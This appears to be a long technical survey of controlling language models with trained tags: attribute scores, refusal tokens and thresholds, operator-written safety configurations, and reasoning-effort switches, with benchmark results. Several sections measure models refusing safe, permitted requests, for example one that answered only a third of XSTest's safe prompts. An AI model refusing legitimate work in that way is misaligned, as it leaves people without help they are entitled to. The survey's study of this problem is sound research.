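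Nobody can calculate this for every possible answer, so the method uses samples. For each of 20,000 prompts, the original SteerLM model Q writes ten answers. Each answer yᵢ receives the weight

wᵢ = P(v | x, yᵢ) · P(yᵢ | x) / Q(yᵢ | x, v)

The division corrects for answers that Q writes more often than the ordinary model would. The method then scales the ten weights to add up to 1 and compares them with the new model's relative preferences among the same ten answers. Training makes an answer more likely if its weight exceeds the model's preference for it, and less likely if the weight is lower.

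Suppose there are only two sampled answers, equally likely under both the ordinary model and Q. The predictor gives the first a 60% chance of having the requested scores and the second a 20% chance, so the scaled weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The new model starts as a copy of Q, so its preferences are 0.5 and 0.5. Training raises the probability of the first answer and lowers that of the second until the preferences are also 0.75 and 0.25.

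The correction raised MT Bench from 8.17 to 8.24 after one round and 8.28 after two. On AlpacaEval, the adjusted win rate fell from 31.1% to 29.9%, which is within the margin of error. These scores don't measure whether the model follows its settings better, because the researchers requested only one combination, with complexity and verbosity at 2 and the other three at 4, and measured whether the answers were good. A direct test would request several levels of verbosity and compare them with the levels the answers were scored at. Even if it passed that test, a model trained this way would inherit any mistakes the predictor makes.

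### Numbers, words and discovered features

A number such as "verbosity:3" means little to a language model before training, whereas a word already has some meaning from pretraining. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala et al., 2024) tested how much this matters for summaries of Reddit posts. A model wrote many summaries, a reward model sorted them into five quality bands, and the first model then trained on them with the band marked in the prompt. The researchers repeated the cycle, each time prompting the model for summaries in the best band.

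One version used five new tokens with no prior meaning as marks, and the other used words from "Excellent" to "Horrible". Both used about 19,000 prompts. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with those of a model trained by standard reinforcement learning, and preferred the version with words 50% of the time and the version with new tokens 36% of the time. When the researchers replaced the five labels with free-form comments from GPT-3.5, the summaries were no better than those of the starting model. These models trained on their own output, so the results may not carry over fully to human demonstrations, but they support using short tags made of ordinary words.

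Abadal Lloret and colleagues also built their own version of SteerLM for dialogue, with numerical scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, and report that its perplexity was very high, which may indicate poor fluency. Their implementation seems a more likely cause than the numerical scores, because it departs from the original SteerLM in several ways, and in HelpSteer numerical scores lowered perplexity from 8.20 to 2.88.

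All these methods require someone to choose the properties before training. A developer who tags length and formality and later wants to control warmth has to label the data again and retrain. Castillo and colleagues, whose 2026 model learned its tags during pretraining, tried to avoid this by discovering the properties automatically. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another model's internal activity into thousands of features, each tending to respond to one kind of text. They filtered and grouped 65,536 such features into 844 tags, each with a plain-language description, and marked each training passage with some of the tags that were present in it and some that were absent.

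A list of 844 tags is too long for anyone to set by hand, so the researchers also tried to translate a one-sentence request into settings. Choosing the tags whose descriptions best matched the request produced settings with a similarity of only 0.03 to those derived from examples of the desired text, where 1 is a perfect match. A trained correction raised this to 0.41. Discovered tags cover far more properties than NVIDIA's nine, but their names are a poor guide to their effects, which weakens the main argument for using tags instead of annotator IDs. Users may not need a list of tags to name the property they want, since in the same study a model fine-tuned to follow plain-language requests could be steered more strongly than one fine-tuned on SteerLM-style scores.

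## Tags that set how readily a model refuses

A pooled model that mixes levels of caution is worse than one that mixes tones, because a user who gets a casual answer instead of a formal one still gets an answer. A hospital may want its assistant to answer a borderline medical question every time, while a homework app for children may want it to refuse every time, so the pooled model's 50% refusal rate suits neither.

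Caution is harder to label than tone or length. An answer's length can be measured without seeing the question, but whether a refusal is right depends on the request and on who is asking. A tag added to existing demonstrations can record only that the annotator refused, not whether the refusal was right. Sensitive requests are also rare in ordinary data, so a developer who wants to control refusals will usually have to collect more of these requests.

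### A first token that predicts the refusal

A refusal token is a special token at the start of the answer. In the training data, every demonstration that declines a request begins with a "refuse" token, and every other demonstration begins with a "respond" token. SFT then proceeds as usual.

Unlike SteerLM's scores, which sit in the prompt, the refusal token belongs to the answer, so the model learns to predict it from the request. Before writing a word, it computes a probability P that the answer begins with the refuse token. The developer chooses a threshold T and applies a simple rule:

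refuse if P > T, otherwise respond

The developer's software inserts the matching token, and the model continues from there. The tag therefore provides a score for how close the model came to refusing, as well as a way to control refusals. An ordinary chat model has no such score because its probability of refusing is spread over many openings, such as "I'm sorry" and "I can't".

Suppose someone asks whether two common painkillers are safe to take together, and the model has learned from equal numbers of answers by the cautious annotator and the forthcoming one. P is then 0.5. The homework app refuses because it sets T to 0.2, while the hospital answers because it sets T to 0.7. Each does the same every time, whereas ordinary sampling would refuse half the time, and neither has to retrain the model.

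The right threshold depends on the cost of each mistake. Treat P as the probability that the model ought to refuse, and suppose that wrongly answering is c times as bad as wrongly refusing. Answering has an expected cost of cP and refusing has an expected cost of 1 − P, so refusing is better when

P > 1 / (1 + c)

The threshold is 0.5 if a wrong answer is as bad as a wrong refusal, and 0.2 if it is four times as bad. These thresholds only work if P is calibrated, meaning that about one in five of the requests with a P of 0.2 should be refused. A fine-tuned model may not be calibrated, so it is safer to try many thresholds on labelled prompts and keep the one that gives an acceptable rate of false refusals or the highest F1 score for refusals.

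The researchers who introduced refusal tokens in December 2024 recommended this kind of search. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 8B on data with about 10,000 refusals and tested it on 1,379 prompts. Training with the token improved F1 even before they adjusted the threshold. One possible reason is that the model has to decide whether to refuse before it starts writing, so the decision doesn't depend on its first few words.

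### What a threshold can't fix

The training data also included about 1,000 contrast examples, which are prompts the model should answer even though they resemble ones it should refuse. One is "How do I kill a Python process?", which contains the word "kill" but is about software. The researchers stressed that such examples are important, and an invented case shows why a threshold can't replace them.

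| Request | P |
|---|---|
| Should refuse, A | 0.9 |
| Should refuse, B | 0.7 |
| Should refuse, C | 0.4 |
| Contrast example, D | 0.5 |
| Contrast example, E | 0.2 |
| Contrast example, F | 0.1 |

With T at 0.3, the model correctly refuses A, B and C but wrongly refuses D. With T at 0.6, it correctly answers D but wrongly answers C. No threshold gets all six right, because D has a higher P than C. Changing T reduces one kind of mistake only by increasing the other. Training on contrast examples can lower the P of requests like D, so the model can wrongly refuse fewer requests without wrongly answering more.

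*Safe Transformer* (2026) shows how badly a model can do on such requests even when the control itself works. Feng, Gambardella and colleagues added a single bit to the middle of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. As with the refusal token, the model predicts the bit and a developer can override it. The researchers trained the model on pairs of examples that shared a prompt. One example had a helpful answer and the bit set to 1, and the other had a refusal and the bit set to 0, so that only the bit explained the difference.

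They tested it on XSTest, a benchmark with 250 safe prompts, chosen to reveal unnecessary refusals, and 200 unsafe ones. The model refused every prompt when the researchers set the bit to refuse, and answered 95.2% of the safe prompts when they set it to respond, about the same as the original model. It did worse when it set the bit itself, refusing 99.5% of the unsafe prompts but answering only 32.8% of the safe ones. The model set the bit to refuse whenever it considered a prompt more likely unsafe than safe. A higher threshold might have let it answer more of the safe prompts, but only if their scores differed from those of the unsafe ones.

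### Separate tokens for separate reasons

The December 2024 experiments also used five refusal tokens, one for each category of request, such as those that raise safety concerns or leave out necessary information. Each token has its own probability, so a developer can set a low threshold for safety and a high one for missing information. The high threshold would make the model guess what the user meant more often instead of declining. A developer who wants only one control can add the five probabilities and apply a single threshold to the total.

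*From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control* (Alagharu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) later described separate directions in the model's internal activity for different categories of refusal. However, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that different refusal directions produce different kinds of refusal message, so it isn't clear how far such categories control when a model refuses rather than how it explains the refusal.

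Five categories are still too few for many deployments. A game developer, for example, may want violent scenes but no hate speech. Each distinction that the original categories missed would require relabeling the data and retraining the model.

### Describing what the model may write

*Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) replaced the fixed categories with a safety configuration, a plain-language description of what the model may and may not produce. The operator, the organisation that builds a product on the model, writes the configuration, which goes into the system message. One example, for a game company, permits blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs.

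A configuration can also change an answer without causing a refusal, whereas a refusal token only controls whether the model refuses or answers as usual. Another example configuration, for a book publisher in Arab and Islamic regions, rules out alcoholic drinks. When asked for a story about a character who opens a bar, the trained model wrote about one that serves juice, coffee and tea.

The researchers divided risky content into eight categories. A configuration can allow any subset of them, which gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations. They used ten templates to word each combination in different ways. They paired each training prompt with four configurations, some that allowed the content and some that didn't, so the model had to use the configuration to tell which answer was right.

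Language models wrote several answers to each pair and judged them. An answer received a large penalty for disallowed content, a medium one for failing to address the request, and a small one for risky content that the configuration allowed. A refusal therefore ranked above an answer with disallowed content but below a helpful answer that stayed within the rules. The researchers used SFT on the better answers, then trained the model to prefer better answers to worse ones, with the pairwise loss that CAPO uses to compare annotators.

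They measured success with the CoSA-Score, which is the average over all responses of

h × f

Here h is helpfulness, from 0 to 1, and f is 1 if the response follows the configuration and −1 if it doesn't. A response with helpfulness 0.8 scores 0.8 if the configuration allows it and −0.8 if it doesn't, and a refusal scores 0.

The score does not distinguish correct refusals from wrong ones, since both get zero. It also counts the harm of a disallowed answer as equal to the benefit of an allowed one, so answering raises the expected score whenever the answer is more likely than not to be allowed. This corresponds to c = 1 in the threshold formula, a value too low for many medical or legal products.

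The test had 3,200 prompts and eight configurations, three of which involved categories that the researchers had left out of training (weapons, drugs and sexual content). The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

| Method | CoSA-Score, seen configurations | CoSA-Score, unseen | Helpful and allowed, unseen | Helpful but disallowed, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration in the prompt, no training | 0.182 | 0.091 | 14.7% | 2.9% |
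| The same, with five examples | 0.217 | 0.141 | 20.2% | 3.0% |
| SFT | 0.238 | 0.189 | 40.4% | 15.8% |
| SFT and preference training | 0.408 | 0.293 | 42.8% | 8.0% |

Both the trained and untrained models scored lower on unseen configurations, which suggests that those prompts were harder. Full training improved on putting the configuration in the prompt by 0.226 for seen configurations and 0.202 for unseen ones, so most of the benefit carried over to categories the model hadn't trained on.

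SFT alone produced many more helpful answers than the untrained model, but also five times as many disallowed ones. Preference training halved the number of disallowed answers without reducing the number of helpful, allowed ones. Tagged demonstrations alone may not be enough to control caution, because they show the model answers that fit the configuration but never ones that break it.

GPT-4o judged the responses, and GPT-4o models had also written the training answers, so its scores may have been biased towards a familiar style. The researchers therefore ran a human evaluation with 200 prompts and five realistic configurations, written by specialists. The trained model gave helpful, allowed answers 77.0% of the time and helpful but disallowed ones 8.0% of the time, compared with 64.5% and 23.5% for a model given the configuration and five examples in its prompt. The gap is only rough evidence,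 because one person rated every response and the comparison model had a different starting point. Both models did worst on requests that the configuration only partly allowed.

### Who may choose a permissive setting

The main objection to this approach is that a user might gain access to a permissive setting, or an operator might choose one for a bad reason. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and propose that only authorised people, such as an organisation's own safety experts, may submit a configuration. The company that provides the model would review the configuration and change it if necessary, and end users could not edit it.

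Si, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, also keep users from changing the setting. In a single round of SFT, they trained one model with several safety modes and with tags for American and Chinese content policies. The server adds each mode's tag, a random string, to the system message, where users never see it. This restricts users but not operators, and if a company publishes the model's weights, anyone can become an operator without passing a review.

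One response is to offer only settings that make a model stricter. In *MOSAIC*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept a model's weights fixed and learned a few vectors for each restricted topic. The operator places these vectors before the user's request. If an app for teenagers loses its vectors, users get the ordinary model with its usual safeguards.

The topics were addiction, alcohol, betting, horror and sex, and the requests were ones that mainstream models normally answer. When a request fell under an active topic, the training target was a standard refusal. For other requests, training penalised any difference between the model's next-token probabilities with the vectors and without them:

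KL(p without vectors ‖ p with vectors)

This quantity is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. Like contrast examples, it discourages unnecessary refusals, but it teaches the model to keep its whole original answer rather than just to give some answer.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Correct refusals, one topic active | False refusals, one topic | Correct refusals, four topics | False refusals, four topics |
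|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | 76.7% | 10.2% | 44.5% | 13.9% |
| LoRA adapter trained with SFT | 99.4% | 7.3% | 98.9% | 6.1% |
| Five learned vectors per topic | 99.8% | 4.3% | 100% | 1.8% |

The vectors contain about 20,500 numbers per topic, compared with 33.6 million in the adapter. But the test requests came from the same generated collection as the training requests, and a request about alcohol is easy to recognise. The results provide little evidence about the harder task of separating acceptable from unacceptable requests within a topic, which is where annotators tend to disagree. Stricter settings also don't help the hospital or the game company, which need a model more permissive than the default.

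### A fixed floor

*Beyond Static Alignment* (Si, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes PACT, a system with two layers of policy, for operators that need a more permissive model. A global policy covers the gravest risks, such as child exploitation and mass-casualty weapons. Training builds this policy into the weights, and operators aren't supposed to be able to change it. Each operator can add its own policy for less serious categories.

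The model writes out its decision before it answers. It first checks whether the request falls under one of the risks in the global policy. If it does, the model follows that policy without checking the operator's. Otherwise it classifies the request under the operator's policy and looks up which of three actions the operator has chosen for that category. The actions are to comply, to reject, or to guide, which means declining the risky part while offering safe information or an alternative. The global policy permits only guiding and rejecting.

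Cautious and forthcoming annotators can both accept guiding responses. In tests of the global policy alone, switching from rejecting to guiding raised average helpfulness from 0.169 to 0.259 but lowered the share of safe responses from 98.4% to 95.9%.

PACT, a model trained from Qwen3-8B, was tested on 5,361 requests in five categories that were absent from its training data. Each request came with a randomly chosen instruction either to comply or to guide. PACT's average CoSA-Score was 0.557, compared with 0.425 for gpt-oss-20b, the next best model. PACT scored higher than gpt-oss-20b when told to comply (0.885 against 0.541) but lower when told to guide (0.228 against 0.309). Without the written classification step, PACT's average fell to 0.234, so the model seems to need this step to apply the operator's policy to its answer. The step also makes every answer take longer to produce, and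 a wrong classification leads to a wrong action.

PACT's global policy can fail because it is learned behaviour, although the researchers call it "non-overridable". They also tested PACT on the specialists' prompts from *Controllable Safety Alignment*, which included some requests that the operator allowed but the global policy covered. The global policy is meant to take precedence in these cases, but PACT's responses to them were safe only 83.3% of the time, compared with 99.4% on its own test set. About 7% of requests triggered the global policy, so if that share holds for the specialists' prompts, the lower figure is based on roughly a dozen responses.

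A second check on finished answers can help enforce a minimum level of safety. Zhang and colleagues had their trained model review its own responses and replaced any it judged unsafe with a refusal. On unseen configurations, this cut helpful but disallowed answers from 8.0% to 4.0%, but also cut helpful, allowed ones from 42.8% to 36.6%. *Beyond Static Alignment* also advises organisations to audit operators' policies, particularly in healthcare and education. Auditing the wording can catch an operator who asks for too much, but organisations must test each setting to see whether the model stays within it.

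### What refusal tags do about disagreement

Refusal tags and safety configurations label behaviour rather than people, so they handle disagreement between annotators only indirectly. The refusal token does so most directly. If prompts are assigned to annotators at random, P estimates what share of the team's answers to a prompt would be refusals, and the threshold T works like a voting rule. With T at 0.5, the model refuses when most answers would be refusals, and with T at 0.2, it refuses when more than a fifth would be. The developer can change this rule after training, unlike a majority vote taken before it.

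However, a P of 0.5 can mean that half the annotators always refuse and half never do, or that every annotator is undecided, and telling these cases apart requires annotator IDs. The first case requires choosing between two policies, while the second may only need a clearer guideline.

The token can also select an annotator by accident. The cautious annotator refuses the medical question 90% of the time and the forthcoming one 10%, so the forthcoming annotator wrote 0.45 / 0.5 = 90% of the demonstrations that answer it. A hospital that forces the respond token will therefore usually get that annotator's tone and answer length along with their willingness to answer. A developer could prevent this by asking the cautious annotator to answer some of the questions they would rather refuse, or by adding a separate tag for tone.

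With configurations, annotators no longer settle what the model may say through their own refusals. Whoever writes the configuration has to settle that disagreement in words, down to details such as whether a game may show a severed limb.

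## Switches for how long a model reasons

The clearest use of trained tags in released models is to control how much a model reasons before it answers. A reasoning model writes out its working, sometimes thousands of tokens, before giving a final answer. The working helps with hard mathematics but wastes time and money on simple questions, such as what the capital of France is. Some developers therefore train one model to answer both with and without working, and let the user choose with a tag.

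### How Qwen3 combined two modes

Alibaba's Qwen3 models have a thinking mode and a non-thinking mode. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers trained the largest models in four stages after pretraining:

1. SFT on long worked solutions, to establish a basic pattern of reasoning.
2. RL on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers.
3. SFT on a mixture of answers with and without reasoning.
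4. RL on more than 20 kinds of task, including obedience to the tags.

The third stage introduced the switch. Examples with reasoning carried the tag /think and examples without it carried /no_think, in either the user or system message. The model from the second stage wrote the reasoning examples, so that further SFT would not damage what it had learned. The examples without reasoning covered tasks such as coding, translation and role-playing, and each contained an empty reasoning block. A developer can therefore turn reasoning off by inserting an empty block at the start of the answer, much as they can force a refusal token.

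The model reasons when a prompt has no tag, because the developers left the tag off some of the reasoning examples. If they had left it off some examples without reasoning too, the model would have learned to reason on some untagged prompts but not on others. They also put several tags into some training conversations and taught the model to follow the latest one.

A side effect of the switch is that users can limit how long the model reasons. When the reasoning reaches the limit, software can stop it and insert an instruction to answer now. The model then answers from its unfinished reasoning, although the developers never trained it to do so.

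The Qwen Team tested the 32-billion-parameter model before and after the merge.

| Test | Before merge, reasoning on | After merge, on | After merge, off | After final RL, on | After final RL, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 83.8 | 81.9 | 28.5 | 81.4 | 31.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 31.1 | 65.7 | 31.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 78.4 | 85.0 | 83.2 |
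| LengthCtrl (writing to a set length) | 62.6 | 70.6 | 84.9 | 73.5 | 87.3 |

After the merge, the model scored one or two points lower on the hardest problems but followed instructions better. The Qwen Team suspects that the losses came from training on a broader range of tasks, not from combining the modes, and accepted the losses for the sake of versatility. Nobody can check this from the reported figures, because they don't include a model trained on the same broader tasks with reasoning always on. The gains could also have come from the broader tasks.

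SFT alone didn't make the switch reliable. On conversations with tags inserted at random, the model scored 88.7 after the merge and 98.9 after the final RL. If the score is the percentage of correct switches, errors fell from about one in nine to one in ninety. Preference training after SFT similarly improved control over safety configurations.

A model may also keep reasoning to some extent when reasoning is switched off, as *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) argues Qwen3-8B does in its non-thinking mode. In that paper's training experiments, teaching reasoning first and adding the non-thinking mode later gave better control than training on both from the start. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* suggests this is because long reasoning examples dominate training and crowd out concise answers, so it recommends a larger share of examples without reasoning.

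### An on/off message and three levels of effort

NVIDIA's *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes a family of models whose reasoning is switched on or off by writing "detailed thinking on" or "detailed thinking off" in the system message. To teach the switch, the developers took prompts from the reasoning data and added a second answer without reasoning, so the inputs for the two answers differed only in the system message. They then used RL to reward the largest model for enclosing its reasoning in markers when the switch was on and for omitting the markers when it was off.

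The dataset has about 3.9 million examples labelled as reasoning on and 29 million labelled as reasoning off, although the reasoning examples are much longer. The switch seems to have worked even in science, where all 708,920 examples have reasoning on. With reasoning off, the 49-billion-parameter model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 66.7 to 50.0, close to the 50.5 of the Llama model it came from.

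The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 generated the answers with reasoning, and Llama and Qwen models generated those without, so the switch is also a kind of annotator ID, with language models in place of annotators. These models are far easier to tell apart than people, because their answers differ from the first few tokens, whereas single VariErr explanations were hard to attribute. Software can check whether an answer contains a reasoning block, but it can't easily check whether an answer has the nurse's bedside manner. The success of these switches is therefore good evidence that a model can learn a tag with a large, obvious effect, but very little evidence that it can learn an individual annotator's habits.

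OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models offer three reasoning levels instead of two. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained the models to respond to a phrase in the system message such as "Reasoning: low", where the level can also be medium or high. It gives no details of the training examples for each level. The table compares the effect of all three controls on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems.

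| Model | Setting | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 20.2% |
| | On | 72.9% |
| Llama-Nemotron Super (49B) | Off | 16.7% |
| | On | 60.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Low | 50.4% |
| | Medium | 80.0% |
| | High | 92.5% |

These effects are much larger than that of HelpSteer's complexity setting. Reasoning changes what the model can work out, as well as how it writes. The effect is small on tasks that need little reasoning. When effort was raised from low to high, gpt-oss-120b's score rose from 85.9% to 90.0% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and fell from 90.6% to 89.9% on a set of health conversations with criteria that several physicians agreed on.

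An effort level also doesn't fix the amount of reasoning. It affects how readily the model reasons, but the length of the reasoning depends largely on the question. On questions designed to reveal social bias, *BiasTrace* (2026) found that gpt-oss-120b wrote an average of 86 tokens of reasoning at medium effort and 24 at low effort, where at least half the answers had no reasoning. OpenAI reports that the smaller gpt-oss-20b used more than 20,000 tokens per problem on AIME.

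### Why Qwen split its models

In July 2025, three months after releasing Qwen3, Qwen abandoned the switch. Citing conversations with users, it said it would train instruct and thinking models separately "so we can get the best quality possible" (announcement reproduced by the cloud company Nebius, 2025). Instruct models here answer without a separate reasoning stage.

Qwen published scores comparing its new 235-billion-parameter instruct model to the old model with reasoning off, and its new thinking model to the old model with reasoning on.

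| Test | Old model, reasoning off | New instruct model | Old model, reasoning on | New thinking model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 24.7 | 70.3 | 81.5 | 92.3 |
| GPQA | 62.9 | 77.5 | 71.1 | 81.1 |
| IFEval | 83.2 | 88.7 | 83.4 | 87.8 |
| Arena-Hard v2 (open-ended requests) | 52.0 | 79.2 | 61.5 | 79.7 |

Qwen changed much more than the number of models, so this is weaker evidence than it first seems that keeping two behaviours in one set of weights lowers quality. Qwen had spent three more months improving the model's reasoning, and the new thinking model reasons for longer. On hard problems, Qwen also allowed it up to 81,920 tokens of output. The old model's AIME score matches the one in the technical report, where the limit was 38,912.

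The instruct model's gains are even harder to attribute to the split. Its score on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, rose from 12.2 to 54.3, and removing a reasoning mode probably wouldn't restore that many facts. The jump on AIME suggests that the new model now does much of its reasoning in the visible answer. If so, it has partly learned to reason without the label, and its AIME score doesn't show what the old non-thinking mode lost.

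The earlier merge gives a better estimate for the thinking mode, since the 32-billion-parameter model lost 1.9 points on AIME 2024 at that stage. That is small compared with the 10.8 points the new thinking model gained on AIME 2025, although the models and problems differ. The non-thinking mode has no such estimate because the Qwen Team didn't report a comparable model trained only to answer directly. A fair test would train one tagged model on both sets of examples and a separate model on each set, using the same data and number of training passes.

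With reasoning switched off, the 8-billion-parameter Llama-Nemotron model scored 36.6 on the mathematics benchmark MATH500, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 50.4. The 49-billion-parameter model scored 74.0, about the same as Llama 3.3 70B Instruct (73.8), but did worse on AIME 2024 (16.7 against 25.8). A small model may have less capacity to learn both ways of answering, but NVIDIA's training also changed many other things, so the comparison is rough.

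Junyang Lin, who led the Qwen team at the time, later gave a commercial reason for the split in *From Reasoning to Agentic Thinking*. Many customers wanted fast, cheap and easily steered answers for large batches of routine work, and had little use for a combined model. Separate models also let the team solve each mode's data problems on its own. Lin considers data the hard part of merging and concedes that the team didn't get everything right. On this account, the problems with merging came at least partly from poorly balanced examples, not from sharing weights as such, so better data could reduce them.

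### What developers did next

Qwen soon extended the split to its 30-billion-parameter models. In *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison called this a reversal of Qwen's April approach. Other developers disagreed about the best design. Cho (2025) describes OpenAI's GPT-5 as a set of separate models with a router that decides whether a question needs complex reasoning, and DeepSeek-V3.1 as a single model with both modes. The Korean company NAVER had also chosen a single model, according to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025).

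The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a compromise between separate and joint training. The developers first trained an instruct model and a reasoning model separately, then averaged their weights:

θ = α · θ(thinking) + (1 − α) · θ(non-thinking)

With α at 0.5, each weight in the new model is halfway between the corresponding weights in the two original models. The developers then fine-tuned the new model on prompts that had an answer in each mode, to stop it from confusing the modes. They chose this method partly because the best mixture of training examples varies between models, and finding it would take repeated training runs.

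Qwen seems to have returned to switchable models. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tests several Qwen3.5 models with reasoning on and off. Turning it on raised accuracy from 53.4% to 67.0% for the 27-billion-parameter model but lowered it from 58.6% to 54.0% for the 4-billion-parameter one, so the default setting still matters. These tests are only indirect evidence of how Qwen trained the models, but they suggest that it no longer thought the drawbacks of combining the two modes were too great.

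Adjustable levels of reasoning effort have also become more common. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) compares 15 open-weight models, six of which have such a setting. DeepSeek V4 and GLM 5.2 offer "high" and "max", while Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, accepts any value on a continuous scale.

### Settings in commercial products

By October 2026, many leading commercial models had an effort setting. *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models do data work for large companies, reports average scores at each effort level.

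| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.3 | 45.1 | 47.6 | 51.8 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 19.5 | 28.2 | 30.7 | 36.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.3 | 26.9 | 26.2 | Same as high |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 21.1 | 26.3 | 24.4 | Same as high |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21.6 | Same as high | 20.5 | 25.4 |

Each increase in reasoning effort helped the GPT-6 and Claude models, but Gemini and Qwen did slightly worse at high effort than at medium. Longer reasoning may have hurt Qwen 3.8 Max by filling its context window, the limit on how much text a model can handle at once. All 65 runs that exceeded this limit were Qwen's. Effort level names aren't comparable across companies, since some models treat two levels as the same setting.

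Companies also offer style settings, such as the verbosity setting for developers and the choice of ChatGPT personalities that OpenAI launched with GPT-5 in August 2025. Such a setting could be a trained tag or hidden instructions that the company adds to the prompt. An effort setting could also rely on software that cuts the reasoning short, as with Qwen3's budget, or sends the question to another model, as with GPT-5's router. Scores like those in *Argo-Bench* show that a setting works but not which of these methods it uses.

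Qwen3, Llama-Nemotron, gpt-oss, HyperCLOVA X THINK and A.X K1 are all documented as having been trained on the setting itself, which in each case controls reasoning. For personality, OpenAI documents only a trained default. It says gpt-oss's personality resembles ChatGPT's because of similar RL, but this doesn't show whether it also trained the other personalities that ChatGPT users can select.

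## Whether trained tags do better than plain-language instructions

A developer may not need tagged demonstrations if hidden instructions can give a chatbot a personality. Chat models respond to requests such as "be brief and formal", partly because developers have trained them to follow instructions and partly because their pretraining text includes descriptions of writing styles as well as examples of them. A persona prompt is a longer request of this kind, usually placed in the system message. For example, a developer might write, "You are a careful pharmacist. Answer in two or three plain sentences, and mention side effects only if they are serious."

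That prompt takes a minute to write. With SteerLM's method, the developer would need thousands of answers scored for length and complexity, and no combination of those scores could express the condition about side effects. After a complaint, the developer can reword the prompt the same afternoon, whereas a new tag requires more labelling and another training run. Anyone can also read the prompt and see what the developer asked for, which is much harder with "complexity:2" or a set of adapter weights.

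Adapters usually imitated individual annotators better than written profiles did, possibly because a prompt can't convey a style that nobody has put into words. But a prompt can name tone, length and complexity directly, so a tag for any of them is worth training only if it has some advantage over a plain request.

### How training strengthens plain instructions

A developer can improve a model's response to plain-language instructions about style by giving each demonstration a system message that describes the manner of the answer. The descriptions need to vary. A model trained with nine tags has to learn only nine meanings, but if thousands of demonstrations have different descriptions, memorising each one helps very little. The model lowers its loss more by learning how descriptions in general relate to answers, and it can then follow a description it has never seen.

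The descriptions must also contain information that the question doesn't. If every medical question comes with a request for formality, the model can learn to write formally about medicine without using the request. Developers can prevent this by pairing the same question with several descriptions and a different answer for each. The safety configurations in *Controllable Safety Alignment* were plain-language system messages of this kind, and training on them improved the model's behaviour even for categories of risk left out of training.

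A trained tag has an unfair advantage when compared with an instruction the model has had little training to follow. Even so, untrained instructions do well in some comparisons.

### Prompting against fine-tuning

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding numbers to its internal state as it writes, with prompting and fine-tuning. The task was to make Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in their answers. The methods that needed training had up to 144 examples per concept, half of which expressed it.

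The test used ten instructions per concept, such as ordinary questions that had nothing to do with it. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it incorporated the concept (c), how well it addressed the instruction (i) and how fluent it was (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A method therefore can't score well just by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge".

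In *AxBench*, prompting came first and fine-tuning second. Most forms of activation steering did worse, including those based on sparse autoencoders. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly rebuts the result for sparse autoencoders, reporting that they come close to *AxBench*'s score for LoRA fine-tuning when a supervised procedure selects and labels the features. However, prompting had already beaten fine-tuning, including LoRA.

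*AxBench* doesn't test tags directly. Its fine-tuned models learned one concept at a time from about 72 positive examples, while SteerLM's model learned several attributes together from a large collection of conversations. The *AxBench* result suggests that, when a model already understands a concept, describing it in plain language works better than fine-tuning on a few dozen examples.

Whether prompting or LoRA works better can depend on the model. When Castillo and colleagues used the same kind of concepts with newer models, prompting Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gave an average concept score of 1.19, compared with 1.03 for LoRA. With Pythia-2.8B, an older model that the researchers had given only basic chat training, prompting scored 0.45 and LoRA 0.89. Answers with no steering scored about 0.28, so the plain instruction had little effect on the weaker model.

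### Why "formal" is easier than "informal"

Prompting also works less well when the requested tone differs from the model's usual one. In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) tested nine chat models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. They asked ten open-ended questions in each of nine languages and added an instruction in English, such as to respond "informally, in a relaxed, conversational way".

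A language model judged whether each answer was casual, neutral or formal, and separately whether it answered the question. Let r be the average score for the requested tone and o the average score for relevance, both converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The reported result, as a percentage, is

2 × r × o / (r + o)

If every answer is relevant but neutral in tone, r is 0.5 and o is 1, and the model scores 67%, so the score isn't the share of answers that succeeded.

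The table gives averages over the nine models for three pairs of opposites. Fixed steering adds the same amount of a "formal" or "humorous" direction to the model's internal state throughout. Adaptive steering learns from 60 examples how much to add at each point.

| Requested manner | Plain instruction | Fixed steering | Adaptive steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 99.2 | 98.2 | 99.3 |
| Informal | 41.5 | 48.1 | 15.4 |
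| Serious | 98.2 | 96.5 | 97.6 |
| Humorous | 83.9 | 61.5 | 75.8 |
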